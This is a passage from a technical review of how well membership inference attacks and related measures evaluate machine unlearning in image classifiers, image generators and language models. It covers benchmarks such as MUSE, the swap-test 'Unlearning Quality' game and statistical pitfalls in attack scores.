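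The pattern was less regular on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For the sparsity method, the true positive rate was 0.8% on random images, 2.4% on vulnerable images alone and 6.3% on vulnerable images in a mixture. For SCRUB, the corresponding rates were 6.0%, 11.7% and 10.9%.

The highest rate came from text. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had the models unlearn memorised sequences of seven tokens (words or parts of words). When the unlearning method was based on gradient ascent, RULI identified up to 54% of the forgotten sequences at a false positive rate of 1%.

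To measure how much of this comes from the new attack and how much from the choice of examples, Naderloui and colleagues changed one at a time on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Attack and examples | SCRUB | Sparsity method |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, one class | 53.8%, 1.1% | 50.2%, 0.5% |
| RULI, one class | 53.3%, 1.7% | 51.7%, 1.4% |
| U-LiRA, vulnerable in a mixture | 62.8%, 8.6% | 55.7%, 1.6% |
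| RULI, vulnerable in a mixture | 65.5%, 11.8% | 54.4%, 1.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the choice of examples. RULI does modestly better than U-LiRA against SCRUB and slightly worse against the sparsity method. An average-case attack gains much less from the same examples. When RULI and the average-case attack both targeted vulnerable images, RULI's true positive rate was on average about 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 9 times as high on CIFAR-100.

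RULI also takes less computation than U-LiRA. Naderloui and colleagues report that, for 1,200 examples, RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, while U-LiRA takes 270 times as much. RULI's figure can't include the search for vulnerable images, because that search alone used 256 shadow models.

Random forget sets can also reveal severe leakage. Xiao and colleagues used SalUn to remove a random 20% of CIFAR-10's training images. An attack that looked for ordinary members, without accounting for unlearning, was 51.87% accurate, but RULI was 92.38% accurate. SalUn's random labels probably made the model's confidence on the forgotten images abnormally low. Against SCRUB and the sparsity method, RULI was about 70% accurate, far higher than in Naderloui and colleagues' random test. Xiao and colleagues' much larger forget set may explain part of the difference.

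Xiao and colleagues' own method, SALA, reduced RULI's accuracy to 52%. But SALA moves the model's confidence on each forgotten example towards the value expected of a model that never saw it, and RULI relies on that confidence. The low score is therefore weaker evidence of unlearning than it would be for a method that wasn't designed around that confidence.

### The safest method was the furthest from retraining

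The sparsity method leaked least in these tests but was easier than SCRUB to distinguish from retraining, and a single score could not have shown both results. The privacy attack was only 54.4% accurate against the sparsity method. On vulnerable images in a mixture, the test of closeness to retraining was 81.1% accurate against the sparsity method and 67.4% against SCRUB.

A likely reason is that the sparsity method also made the model forget images it was supposed to keep. On CIFAR-10, a retrained model classified 96% of the retained vulnerable images correctly. Accuracy on those images was 45% after the sparsity method and averaged 65% across the four methods. Accuracy on the whole retain set was still about 95% or more after the sparsity method, SCRUB and NegGrad+, so the loss did not show up in overall accuracy. When Naderloui and colleagues set far fewer weights to zero, accuracy on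 the vulnerable images changed by only one or two percentage points.

### How exact is a 1% false positive rate?

Many of these results depend on a false positive rate of 1%, which is hard to measure. The 600 target images are divided equally into retained, forgotten and held-out sets, so a 1% rate means two false positives among 200 held-out images. With that count, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's real false positive rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The difference between 1% and 3% for random images in the first results table therefore means little, but a rate of 22.8% is much harder to attribute to chance.

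Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, identify a further problem, which more images would not solve. Evaluators usually pool the scores of many examples and choose one threshold for all. The pooled false positive rate is the average of the rates for individual examples, which may vary widely. Suppose a threshold never falsely flags nine examples as training data, but falsely flags a tenth 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 1%. Correctly identifying the tenth example therefore counts as a success at a 1% false positive rate, although the rate for that example is 10%.

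In their experiments with ordinary membership inference, pooling made the average person look more exposed than using a separate threshold for each example did. They propose a correction that takes little compute. For each example, the evaluator subtracts the average score of models that never trained on it and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, every example then has the same false positive rate at any threshold. With 64 shadow models, the corrected result came close to a reference that used 4,096.

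Jälkö and colleagues also found that shadow models vary too little when their training sets come from one limited pool. If each set contains a share s of the pool, the variance due to the choice of data falls to about 1 − s times its true value. When s is one half, as in Hayes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a true AUC of 0.60 would be measured as 0.64 if all the variation came from the choice of data.

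They did not study unlearning, so the size of either error in RULI's results is unknown. But RULI attacks many examples in one unlearned model and pools their scores, so the warning about thresholds applies. That warning casts more doubt on the exact rates, and possibly on the ranking of methods, than on the finding that vulnerable examples leak more. For SCRUB, attack accuracy, which doesn't depend on a 1% threshold, also rose from 52% on random images to 68% on vulnerable ones in a mixture.

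### What the worst case means for an ordinary request

Most deletion requests will not involve the most memorised records. If 2.5% of requests concern vulnerable images, GA+ leaves 22.8% of those identifiable, and the attack only guesses on the rest, it will identify about 1.5% of all forgotten images, barely above the 1% of unseen images it wrongly identifies as training data. This average describes the ordinary request fairly well but hides a serious failure for the people whose images are vulnerable.

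Even for a vulnerable record, an accusation of membership may be wrong if few candidates are members. Jebreel and colleagues raised this problem. With GA+'s rates, 96% of accusations would be correct if half the candidates were forgotten examples, but only 19% if one in a hundred were.

The mixed forget sets were also unusual because about half of their images were vulnerable. Naderloui and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 5% vulnerable images, much closer to the natural share. The attack's true positive rate against SCRUB was still 8.7% on the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy was 68.5%, so the leakage evidently did not depend on the artificially high share.

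A person asking for deletion usually can't know whether the model memorised their record, and some groups face a higher risk than others. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked models that had been trained on seven medical datasets and had not undergone unlearning. Overall success was close to chance, but for a few patients it was nearly perfect. In emergency-department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

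Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, found a similar inequality after unlearning. They fine-tuned language models on Enron emails, some containing phone numbers. They compared forgetting random emails with forgetting the same emails after changing only the area code to the rarest one in the data, so any difference came from the area code. They also tested real emails with rare area codes. Their score is the attack's AUC on the unlearned model minus its AUC on a retrained model, divided by the retrained model's AUC.

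| GPT-2, attack based on the loss | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Real emails with rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| After SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

SCRUB hardly reduced the leakage for any group, so most of the inequality existed before unlearning. Across the methods, attacks and datasets, random forget sets understated the leakage for rare records by at least 20% in most cases. One exception was the larger model, Llama-2, where gradient ascent pushed the loss-based AUC below the retrained model's for all three groups, and furthest for the random emails.

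Naderloui and colleagues did not test deletion requests handled one at a time. SCRUB might do better on those than it did on the mixtures, because batch averaging could not weaken the removal of a memorised record. Companies that process requests together could group records by how strongly the model has memorised them, but measuring that usually requires training many models.

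## When retraining from scratch does not get the best score

A weak attack can miss leakage, but an attack can also score above or below chance on a model that never trained on the forget set. An approximate unlearning method sometimes gets a better attack score than retraining, even though retraining removes the forget set completely. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) addresses this problem by proposing a measure on which retraining gets a perfect score in theory, whichever attack the evaluator uses.

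### Unequal comparison sets

If the forgotten pictures are harder to classify than the test pictures, an attack can tell the two sets apart even on a model retrained without either.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier retrained without 5% of its training images. The retrained classifier labeled 59.2% of these forgotten images correctly, compared with 67.1% of other images it was not trained on. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the classifier is right would be 46% accurate, or 54% with the guesses reversed, so retraining fails by the 50% target. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower on the forgotten images in all four of the paper's combinations of network and dataset.

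Choosing the forget set at random helps, but small random sets still differ by chance. If a classifier labels 70% of unseen images correctly, and the forget and test sets each have 200 random images, the gap between its accuracies on the two sets has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A gap of that size shifts this attack's accuracy by about 2.3 points. Larger sets reduce the error, unless the two sets differ in kind. *DUSK* (2025) notes that this can happen with text, where forgotten passages may share knowledge with the retained ones and unseen passages may not.

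A score of 50% is therefore neither necessary for successful unlearning nor, as earlier cases showed, sufficient. Perfect unlearning guarantees only that the score *averages* 50% when the examples the model trains on and then forgets are chosen at random.

### The game and its score

Tu and colleagues build their measure on this average. They borrow the idea of a game from cryptography, where researchers judge a protocol by how often an opponent can guess its secret. The game has four steps:

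1. Chance divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set. The forget and test sets are the same size.
2. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then applies the unlearning method to the forget set.
3. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives examples from the forget set or from the test set.
4. The attacker queries the unlearned model and guesses which set the examples came from.

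The evaluator can sample sensitive records more often so that leakage about them counts for more. The experiments weighted all examples equally.

For one division of the data, let d be the rate at which the attacker answers "member" for forgotten examples minus the rate for test examples. The *advantage* is the size of the average of d over all possible divisions, ignoring its sign. *Unlearning Quality* is

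Q = 1 − (the largest advantage that any efficient attacker can achieve).

A value of 1 means that no such attacker can do better than guessing, and 0 means that some attacker is always right.

Averaging d across divisions before taking the absolute value cancels the attacker's biases. Every division has a counterpart with the same retain set but with the forget and test sets swapped. Because a retrained model depends only on the retain set, retraining produces the same distribution of models in both. If the attacker favours one group of examples because they are easy, this raises d in one division and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Every attacker therefore has an advantage of zero against retraining, so Q = 1.

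Tu and colleagues also prove a limit for certified unlearning. The advantage is at most

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, this limit is about 0.10, so Q is at least 0.90. A measured advantage above the limit would refute the claimed parameters. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the limit is useless because it is above 1, the largest possible advantage.

### The swap test

Nobody can train models on every possible division, so Tu and colleagues use two. They pick one division at random, then swap its forget and test sets and repeat the procedure.

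Suppose the attacker answers "member" for 70% of set A and 40% of set B when querying a retrained model. The forget set's rate minus the other set's rate is +0.3 if A is the forget set and −0.3 if B is, so the two differences cancel. Suppose also that an approximate method leaves traces that raise the attacker's rate of "member" answers by 10 percentage points on whichever set is the forget set.

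| | A forgotten, B unseen | B forgotten, A unseen | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 70% − 40% = +0.3 | 40% − 70% = −0.3 | 0 |
| Approximate method | 80% − 40% = +0.4 | 50% − 70% = −0.2 | 0.1 |

The swap test recovers the 10 points that come from the unlearning method. An evaluator who used only one of the two divisions would have measured +0.4 or −0.2.

Two unrelated random divisions would not work as well, because some examples would be in the forget set both times and others in the test set both times. An attacker with a list of these examples could look up the answer without using the model, and Tu and colleagues prove that such an attacker can have an advantage of 1 even against retraining. After a swap, no example is in the forget set twice or in the test set twice, so such a list would not help the attacker.

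The test requires a second original model, trained on the retain set and the former test set, so it can assess a method but not a single finished model. Tu and colleagues suggest that companies run it on a small scale. On CIFAR-10, the three best approximate methods kept their order with only a tenth of the data. The order partly changed on CIFAR-100, where Fisher Forgetting dropped from second to fourth.

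### Subtracting the retrained model's score

A simpler correction is to run the attack on a retrained model and subtract its score. Fan and colleagues' average gap works on this principle. Tu and colleagues object that the result depends on which examples the model had to forget, and they invent a case with six examples to show it. On a retrained model, the attack estimates these probabilities that each example is a forgotten one:

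| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The attack labels an example "forgotten" when its probability is 0.5 or above. Method 1 leaves traces that raise this probability by 0.1 for each forgotten example, and method 2 raises it by 0.2, so method 2 is worse. If the forget set is D, E and F, neither increase moves any example across the cutoff. The attack therefore gives the same six labels for both methods as for retraining, four of which are correct. Subtracting the retrained model's score from either method's score gives zero, so both methods look perfect.

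If the forget set is A, B and C instead, method 1 takes B to the cutoff, and method 2 takes both B and C there. The swap test combines the two cases:

| | A, B, C forgotten | D, E, F forgotten | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Method 1 | 0 | +1/3 | 1/6 |
| Method 2 | +1/3 | +1/3 | 1/3 |

The example is a good argument against relying on one division, but a weaker one against subtraction. An evaluator who subtracted the retrained model's difference in both divisions and then averaged would also get 1/6 and 1/3. With thousands of examples, some would probably lie close enough to the cutoff to reveal the difference even in a single division. The swap test doesn't save much computation, since it replaces the retrained model with a second original model.

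### The results on CIFAR-10

Tu and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods, including retraining, against a baseline of no unlearning. They removed 10% of the training data and used four population attacks: Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack and three simpler ones based on whether the model's prediction is correct, the model's confidence, and a variant of entropy that accounts for the correct label. The strongest attack is meant to set the Quality score.

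They also calculated a plain attack score, one minus the AUC, and a score from Goel and colleagues' interclass confusion test. Higher is meant to be better on all three. These are the results for models trained without differential privacy:

| Method | One minus AUC | Unlearning Quality | Interclass confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.380 | 0.587 | 0.005 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.248 | 0.576 | 0.033 |
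| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.247 | 0.574 | 0.346 |
| NegGrad | 0.299 | 0.628 | 0.180 |
| SalUn | 0.268 | 0.689 | 0.081 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 0.325 | 0.709 | 0.344 |
| SSD | 0.244 | 0.888 | 0.174 |
| Full retraining | 0.488 | 0.993 | 0.975 |

SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. On the plain score, every approximate method does worse than leaving the model unchanged, and SSD is the worst method in the table. But SSD is by far the best approximate method on Unlearning Quality.

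Tu and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The retrained model's AUC was 0.512, which suggests that the forget and test sets were about equally hard. Unequal difficulty would otherwise be the natural explanation, because the swap test cancels its effect and the plain score does not.

A more likely explanation is that Quality depends on the attack's classifications at one cutoff, while the AUC covers every cutoff. Suppose that after SSD, the model's confidence is between 0.70 and 0.85 on forgotten images and between 0.40 and 0.60 on unseen ones. An attack that labels an image a member only when confidence is above 0.90 will label none of these images members, so its advantage is zero. But every forgotten image has higher confidence than every unseen one, so the AUC is 1.

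The scores for SSD fit this explanation. An AUC of 0.756 means that some cutoff gives a difference of at least 1 − √(2 × 0.244), or about 30 points, between the two sets. SSD's Quality score implies that the best attack in the swap test had an advantage of only 11 points. If the sets were equally hard, a better cutoff would lower SSD's Quality to about 0.70 or less. Tu and colleagues treat SSD's high rank as evidence for the metric because SSD was the most recent of the leading methods, but this evidence is weak when the other two scores conflict with that rank.

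The score of 0.587 for no unlearning is a stronger reason for caution, because nothing had been removed from these models. The best attack had an advantage of only 41 points, or about 71% accuracy. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak attacks and expect the score to fall as attacks improve. Even a perfect attack might not bring it to zero, since some training examples hardly affect the model. The swap test corrects an attack's bias but does not make the attack stronger, so any measured Quality is only an upper limit on the true value.

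All four attacks also judge one example at a time, although the game allows an attacker to examine a group. Tu and colleagues point out that images from one web page are likely to be either all in the training data or all absent. An attacker could therefore combine weak evidence from many images on the same page.

### Does the score follow the privacy guarantee?

Tu and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, so an attack should reveal less. Quality rose as expected for models with no unlearning, from 0.587 without differential privacy to 0.932 at ε = 600 and 0.972 at ε = 50.

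The plain score was less regular. At ε = 50, SalUn scored higher than retraining (0.488 versus 0.479), although only retraining is certain to remove the forget set. By Quality, retraining scored highest at every setting, with at least 0.993.

These results support Quality, but they cannot confirm the theorem about certified unlearning, because its limit is useless at such large values of ε. A smaller experiment tested the theorem at values where the limit is useful, using a certified method for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s. The advantage fell from 0.010 at ε = 0.8 to 0.003 at ε = 0.3. The theorem's limits at those values are 0.76 and 0.30, so the results agree with it but are far below the limits.

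Tu and colleagues also claim that Quality ranks the methods consistently across values of ε, but NegGrad and Fisher Forgetting change order under it. NegGrad scores higher at ε = 50 (0.980 to 0.973) but lower without differential privacy (0.628 to 0.709). Tu and colleagues criticise the plain score because the same two methods change order under that score as ε varies.

### The interclass confusion test

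Goel and colleagues designed their test to plant an error in the model that only the forget set could have caused. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator takes equal numbers of training examples from two classes, such as cats and dogs, and swaps their labels.
2. The evaluator trains the original model on the data with these wrong labels.
3. The unlearning method removes the mislabelled examples.
4. The evaluator counts how often the model still mistakes one of the two classes for the other.

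Mistakes on the forgotten examples show that the model still has them memorized. Membership inference does not test whether the model has kept the general error, which would show up as mistakes on unseen cats and dogs.

The confusion test doesn't require the unlearned model to resemble a particular retrained one. Goel and colleagues point out that a network with random weights contains nothing from the forget set, yet it would score very badly if its weights or outputs were compared with those of a retrained model. With ten classes, such a network would be wrong about 90% of the time but would choose the swapped class only about 10% of the time. It would do well on the test, so evaluators have to check ordinary accuracy separately.

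Tu and colleagues compute the score as one minus the rate of confusion on the forgotten examples. A score of 0.005 without unlearning means that the original model reproduced nearly all the wrong labels, and SSD corrected few of them. One likely reason is that Tu and colleagues swapped the labels of half the examples in each class, so the original model had no consistent evidence about which class was which. As Goel and colleagues explain, a method then has to learn the distinction from the correctly labelled half, but SSD only weakens existing weights, without further training.

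Tu and colleagues object that the score does not fall steadily as ε rises. This objection is weak, because models trained with a larger ε are also more accurate and so make fewer ordinary mistakes between the two classes. Their stronger objection is that the test measures privacy less directly, since it shows whether a method can remove a planted error rather than whether a stranger can identify a patient. The test also requires training a model on deliberately corrupted data, so it cannot assess a model that already exists.

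### Attackers who have both versions

The proof that retraining is perfect assumes that the attacker sees only the unlearned model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, studied attackers who can also query the original model. They found that deleting a record can then reveal that it had been in the training data, even after retraining from scratch.

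Suppose a company's model gives two patients' records a confidence of 0.80 each. After retraining, the confidence is 0.60 on the first and 0.79 on the second. Neither model alone distinguishes the patients clearly, but the change suggests that the company deleted the first record. The retrained model shows how a model treats that record without having trained on it, which a per-example attacker normally has to train many shadow models to find out.

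Chen and colleagues deleted one record at a time from training sets of 5,000 and retrained the model after each deletion. The attacker used shadow models to learn how the outputs of the original and retrained models differ for deleted records and for unseen ones. The table compares the AUC of this attack with that of an ordinary attack on the original model.

| Data and model | Original model only | Both versions |
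|---|---|---|
| Adult (income records), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Insta-NY (Instagram data), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The decision tree's training and test accuracy differed by only about two points, so it was hardly overfitted, and the ordinary attack did no better than guessing. The person whose record was deleted would have been safer from these attacks if it had been kept. Deleting records in groups makes each one harder to pick out. For the Instagram data, deleting 0.2% of the records together lowered the AUC from 0.972 to 0.842.

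Retained records can also become more exposed. Xue and colleagues consider an attacker who asks for their own data to be deleted and queries the model before and after the deletion. For each target example, the attacker subtracts the model's old confidence in the correct label from its new confidence. A model that has memorised a retained image stays confident about it after retraining, while its confidence on unseen images tends to change more. The attacker then checks which of two bell curves fits the change better, as in LiRA, but uses the same two curves for every image.

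This attack was 94% accurate against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and then retrained from scratch without 5% of the data. It reached 84% using only the original model's confidence and 86% using only the retrained model's. The 94% may be unusually high, because accuracy on unseen images fell from 81% to 67% after retraining, a surprisingly large drop for removing 5% of the data. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, accuracy on unseen images hardly changed, and the attack still reached 82%, compared with 70% using either model's confidence alone.

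With language models, an attacker may be able to recover the deleted text itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned models on a set of documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. The attacker knows the first half of a deleted passage and scores each possible next word by

p_after · (p_before / p_after)^w,

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities from the two models and w controls how much the difference counts. Suppose w = 2, and one word falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after deletion while another rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The scores are 0.90 and 0.32, so the attacker chooses the first word, although both models prefer the second. A filter excludes words that the original model considered very unlikely.

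On one benchmark with the small model Phi-1.5, this recovered the rest of the passage exactly in 22.4% of cases, compared with 10.1% using the original model alone and 0.4% using the retrained one. For Llama-2, the gain over the original model was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%.

### Fixing what the attacker can see

Whether these attacks are realistic depends on how the company releases its models. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that companies usually have to take the original model offline as soon as they update it, so an attacker cannot compare the two. Taking it offline makes the attack harder, but an attacker may have saved the original model's answers. If the model was available only online, the attacker must have asked about the right record before it was deleted. If the company published the weights, anyone who kept a copy can test any record later.

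Before choosing a target score, an evaluator has to decide whether the attacker sees only the unlearned model or the original model as well. Retraining gives the attacker an advantage of zero in the first case and is the right standard. If the attacker sees both models, the swap test no longer gives retraining a perfect score, because the original model trained on whichever set the company later deleted, and exchanging the sets therefore changes what the attacker sees.

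A low score from an attack on both versions is therefore not evidence of good unlearning. Removing the data changes the model in a way the attacker can detect, but a company that ignored the request and published the same model twice would leave the attacker no difference to detect. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* found signs of this with an attack that uses both versions to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. The attack's F1 score for forgotten examples combines how many it finds with how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, this score was 79.7% after retraining, 70.7% after SCRUB and 67.8% after gradient ascent.

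Such attacks do measure the risk of releasing both versions, and the remedies depend as much on what is released and how the original model is trained as on the unlearning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, publishing only the predicted label reduced the attack to near chance, although other attacks can partly reconstruct confidence from labels. Differential privacy also worked, but it has to cover the original training run and can make the model less accurate. When Xue and colleagues used it, their attack's score fell to between 51% and 53%, but the models lost 33 to 43 points of accuracy.

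## Language and image generators, where the attack is weak from the start

A membership inference attack's score after unlearning means little without its score before unlearning. On models that generate images or text, the attack's accuracy is often close to chance even before unlearning.

### Attacks on image generators

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed whole categories of pictures from three image generators. Two were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and to generate new ones from the compressed form. The category was the digit 1 for one autoencoder and male faces from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, for the other. The third generator was a much larger diffusion model, and the goal was for it to produce labradors when a user asked for golden retrievers. UNO continues training on the retain set, with a penalty that pushes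 the gradients on the retain and forget sets towards a right angle, so that learning from one set does less to reinforce the other.

The attack treated a low loss as a sign of membership. Within each forgotten category, it had to distinguish training pictures from validation pictures.

| Forgotten category | AUC before unlearning | AUC after UNO | 95% interval after UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 (MNIST) | 0.484 | 0.480 | 0.457–0.505 |
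| Male faces (CelebA) | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.494–0.511 |
| Golden retrievers (ImageNet) | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.431–0.652 |

The scores after unlearning are what they would have been if UNO had done nothing. On CelebA the interval is narrow, so the attack was at chance. On ImageNet there were only 50 pictures on each side, too few to tell a useless attack from a moderately good one. Mandal and Gottwald conclude only that their method does not increase the risk from this attack, which is a fair reading. The scores are not evidence that the models forgot anything.

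A second test did find a difference between the unlearned models and a model trained only on the retain set. Mandal and Gottwald trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 pictures from the forgotten category, then measured how far the category had returned in the pictures it generated. They divided this by the result for the retain-set model. On CelebA the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53 for all four methods tested, so the unlearned models recovered male faces more readily than a model that had not trained on any before the test. On MNIST every ratio was below 0.32. The lowest was 0, for gradient ascent, which had ruined the model's pictures. Each ratio comes from a single run and 128 generated pictures, so small differences between methods mean little.

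Like other tests based on removing whole classes, the relearning test measures general knowledge of a category, not whether a particular photograph was in the training data. Membership inference attacks are meant to detect that membership, but on these models the attack could not do so even before unlearning.

### Min-K% Prob and PrivLeak

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark that applies a membership test to language models, has a much stronger basis for comparison because it can use retrained models. Lee, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books, then tested eight ways of making them forget part of that text. Neither model had seen the text before, so retraining meant repeating only the fine-tuning without the forget set, which takes little compute. The benchmark's six criteria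 include how much text the model can reproduce, how much knowledge of the content it retains, whether it stays useful, and privacy leakage.

For privacy, MUSE uses Min-K% Prob, an attack that *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced to avoid the cost of shadow models. A language model gives a probability to each token of a text, based on the tokens before it. The attack has three steps:

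1. Query the model with the passage and record the probability of every token.
2. Keep only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities. A higher average points to membership.

The method assumes that an unseen passage usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability, while a memorised one contains hardly any. With k = 20, the score for a ten-token passage is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of its two least likely tokens. If those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is −3.45. After the model is trained on the passage, the two lowest might be 0.30 and 0.40, which gives −1.06.

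Lee and colleagues run this attack on the forget set and on held-out passages that the model never saw, and compare its AUC with the AUC on the retrained model:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.50, an unlearned model has a PrivLeak of +50% when its AUC is 0.75 and −50% when its AUC is 0.25. Lee and colleagues count a PrivLeak from −5% to +5% as success.

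The sign of PrivLeak is easy to misread. AUC is usually defined so that a model that still remembers the forget set scores above 0.5. But on the news articles, the original model, which had trained on the forget set five times, has an AUC of almost 0 and a PrivLeak of −99.8%, so the ranking must run from familiar to surprising, the reverse of the usual order. An AUC of 0.25 therefore means that the forgotten passage is the more surprising one in only a quarter of pairs and the model has unlearned too little, while an AUC of 0.75 means that it is more surprising in three quarters of pairs, which is over-unlearning. In both cases, an attacker who knows which way to guess can pick out the forgotten passage in 75% of pairs. Lee and colleagues themselves once mislabel a score of +109.6% as under-unlearning.

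### MUSE's results in 2024 and 2026

The table shows some of the original results. Recitation measures how closely the model's continuation of a forgotten article matches the real text, and usefulness measures how well the model answers questions about retained articles. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Method | PrivLeak, news (%) | PrivLeak, books (%) | Recitation, news | Usefulness, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
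| No unlearning | −99.8 | −57.5 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| Retraining | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | −25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 108.1 | −26.5 | 4.9 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on the retain set | −96.1 | −40.2 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| Task vectors | −99.8 | −57.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 109.6 | 56.5 | 19.7 | 28.3 |

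Task vectors and Who's Harry Potter both start by overfitting a copy of the model to the forget set. The first subtracts the resulting change in the weights, and the second lowers the probability of words that overfitting made more likely.

On the news articles, gradient ascent comes closest to the retrained model's PrivLeak, but it left the model unable to answer any question about the articles it was supposed to keep. As with image classifiers, a good attack score can come from a ruined model. The attack is still worth running because it can find problems that a recitation test misses. Who's Harry Potter scores almost the same as retraining on recitation (19.7 against 20.8), but it made the forgotten articles so improbable under the model that the attack could distinguish them almost perfectly from articles the model had never seen.

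Newer methods score much better. *GROM* (2026), which edits the weights without fine-tuning, reports a PrivLeak of −3.80% on the news articles and −0.22% on the books. Two older methods exceed +100% on the same news test, including negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to treat the forget set as answers to avoid.

GROM's result on the books is less complete than its PrivLeak suggests. Its recitation score was 2.4, while Lee and colleagues' retrained model scored 14.3, a clear difference that the attack did not detect. GROM also changes only layers 28 to 31, close to the output. Jeon and colleagues' sham method for image classifiers showed that a model changed only near the output can pass an attack on its outputs while its earlier layers remain unchanged.

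*EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can give quite different results depending on which passages the evaluator samples. If a model has seen none of the 100 forgotten and 100 held-out passages in a test, its AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.04 around 0.50. This standard deviation is equivalent to about 8 points of PrivLeak, more than the 5 points allowed for success. Running both models on the same passages cancels part of this error, but probably not all of it.

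### Texts the model saw only once

MUSE's attack works well before unlearning because the models trained on the forget set five times. Developers usually pretrain a language model with about one pass through an enormous body of text, which leaves far less for an attack to detect.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data, the Pile, has a separate test set, so members and non-members come from the same sources. No attack exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code, where the AUC reached about 0.7. On the Pile as a whole, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.521 against the largest model, and the best of the five attacks had 0.558.

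Duan and colleagues give two explanations for the attack's weakness. The first is that the models train on a huge dataset with little repetition. Attacks on another family of models became steadily more successful as the number of passes through the data rose. The second is that texts outside the training data overlap with texts in it. In the average Wikipedia passage that Pythia had not trained on, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences occurred somewhere in the training data, and for medical papers the figure was 41%. It is therefore unclear in what sense such a passage counts as unseen.

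With an attack this weak, a model can pass MUSE's test without any unlearning. MUSE reverses the ranking, so an AUC of 0.521 becomes 0.479. If a retrained model would have scored 0.50, the original model's PrivLeak is (0.479 − 0.50)/0.50 = −4.2%, which is within the range that counts as success. An evaluator who reported only the score after unlearning would credit the method for a passing score that the original model already had.

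Duan and colleagues also changed a few words in passages from the training data, and the attacks then classified the passages as non-members, often more confidently than texts the model had never seen. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a similar effect for paraphrases. Across five models with up to 20 billion parameters, Min-K% Prob's average score fell from 56–62 on original texts to 53–58 on paraphrases. Someone who wants a model to forget a private fact probably doesn't care whether it remembers the exact wording, so even a reliable attack on the original text could miss whether the model still knows the fact.

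### When the date gives the answer away

Some studies had reported much higher success against pretrained models. The Min-K% Prob attack became known for its results on WikiMIA, where it beat the best earlier attack by 7.4% in AUC. The members in WikiMIA are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later, so an attacker could sort them by date without any model.

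*SoK* (2024), a review by Meeus and colleagues, tested this with a classifier that sees only which words a text contains and never queries the language model. It separated members from non-members far better than chance, and the words it relied on most were years. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built similar "blind" attacks for eight published test sets. On all eight, the blind attack beat the best reported attack that used a model. These are four of them:

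| Test set | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (older books) | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
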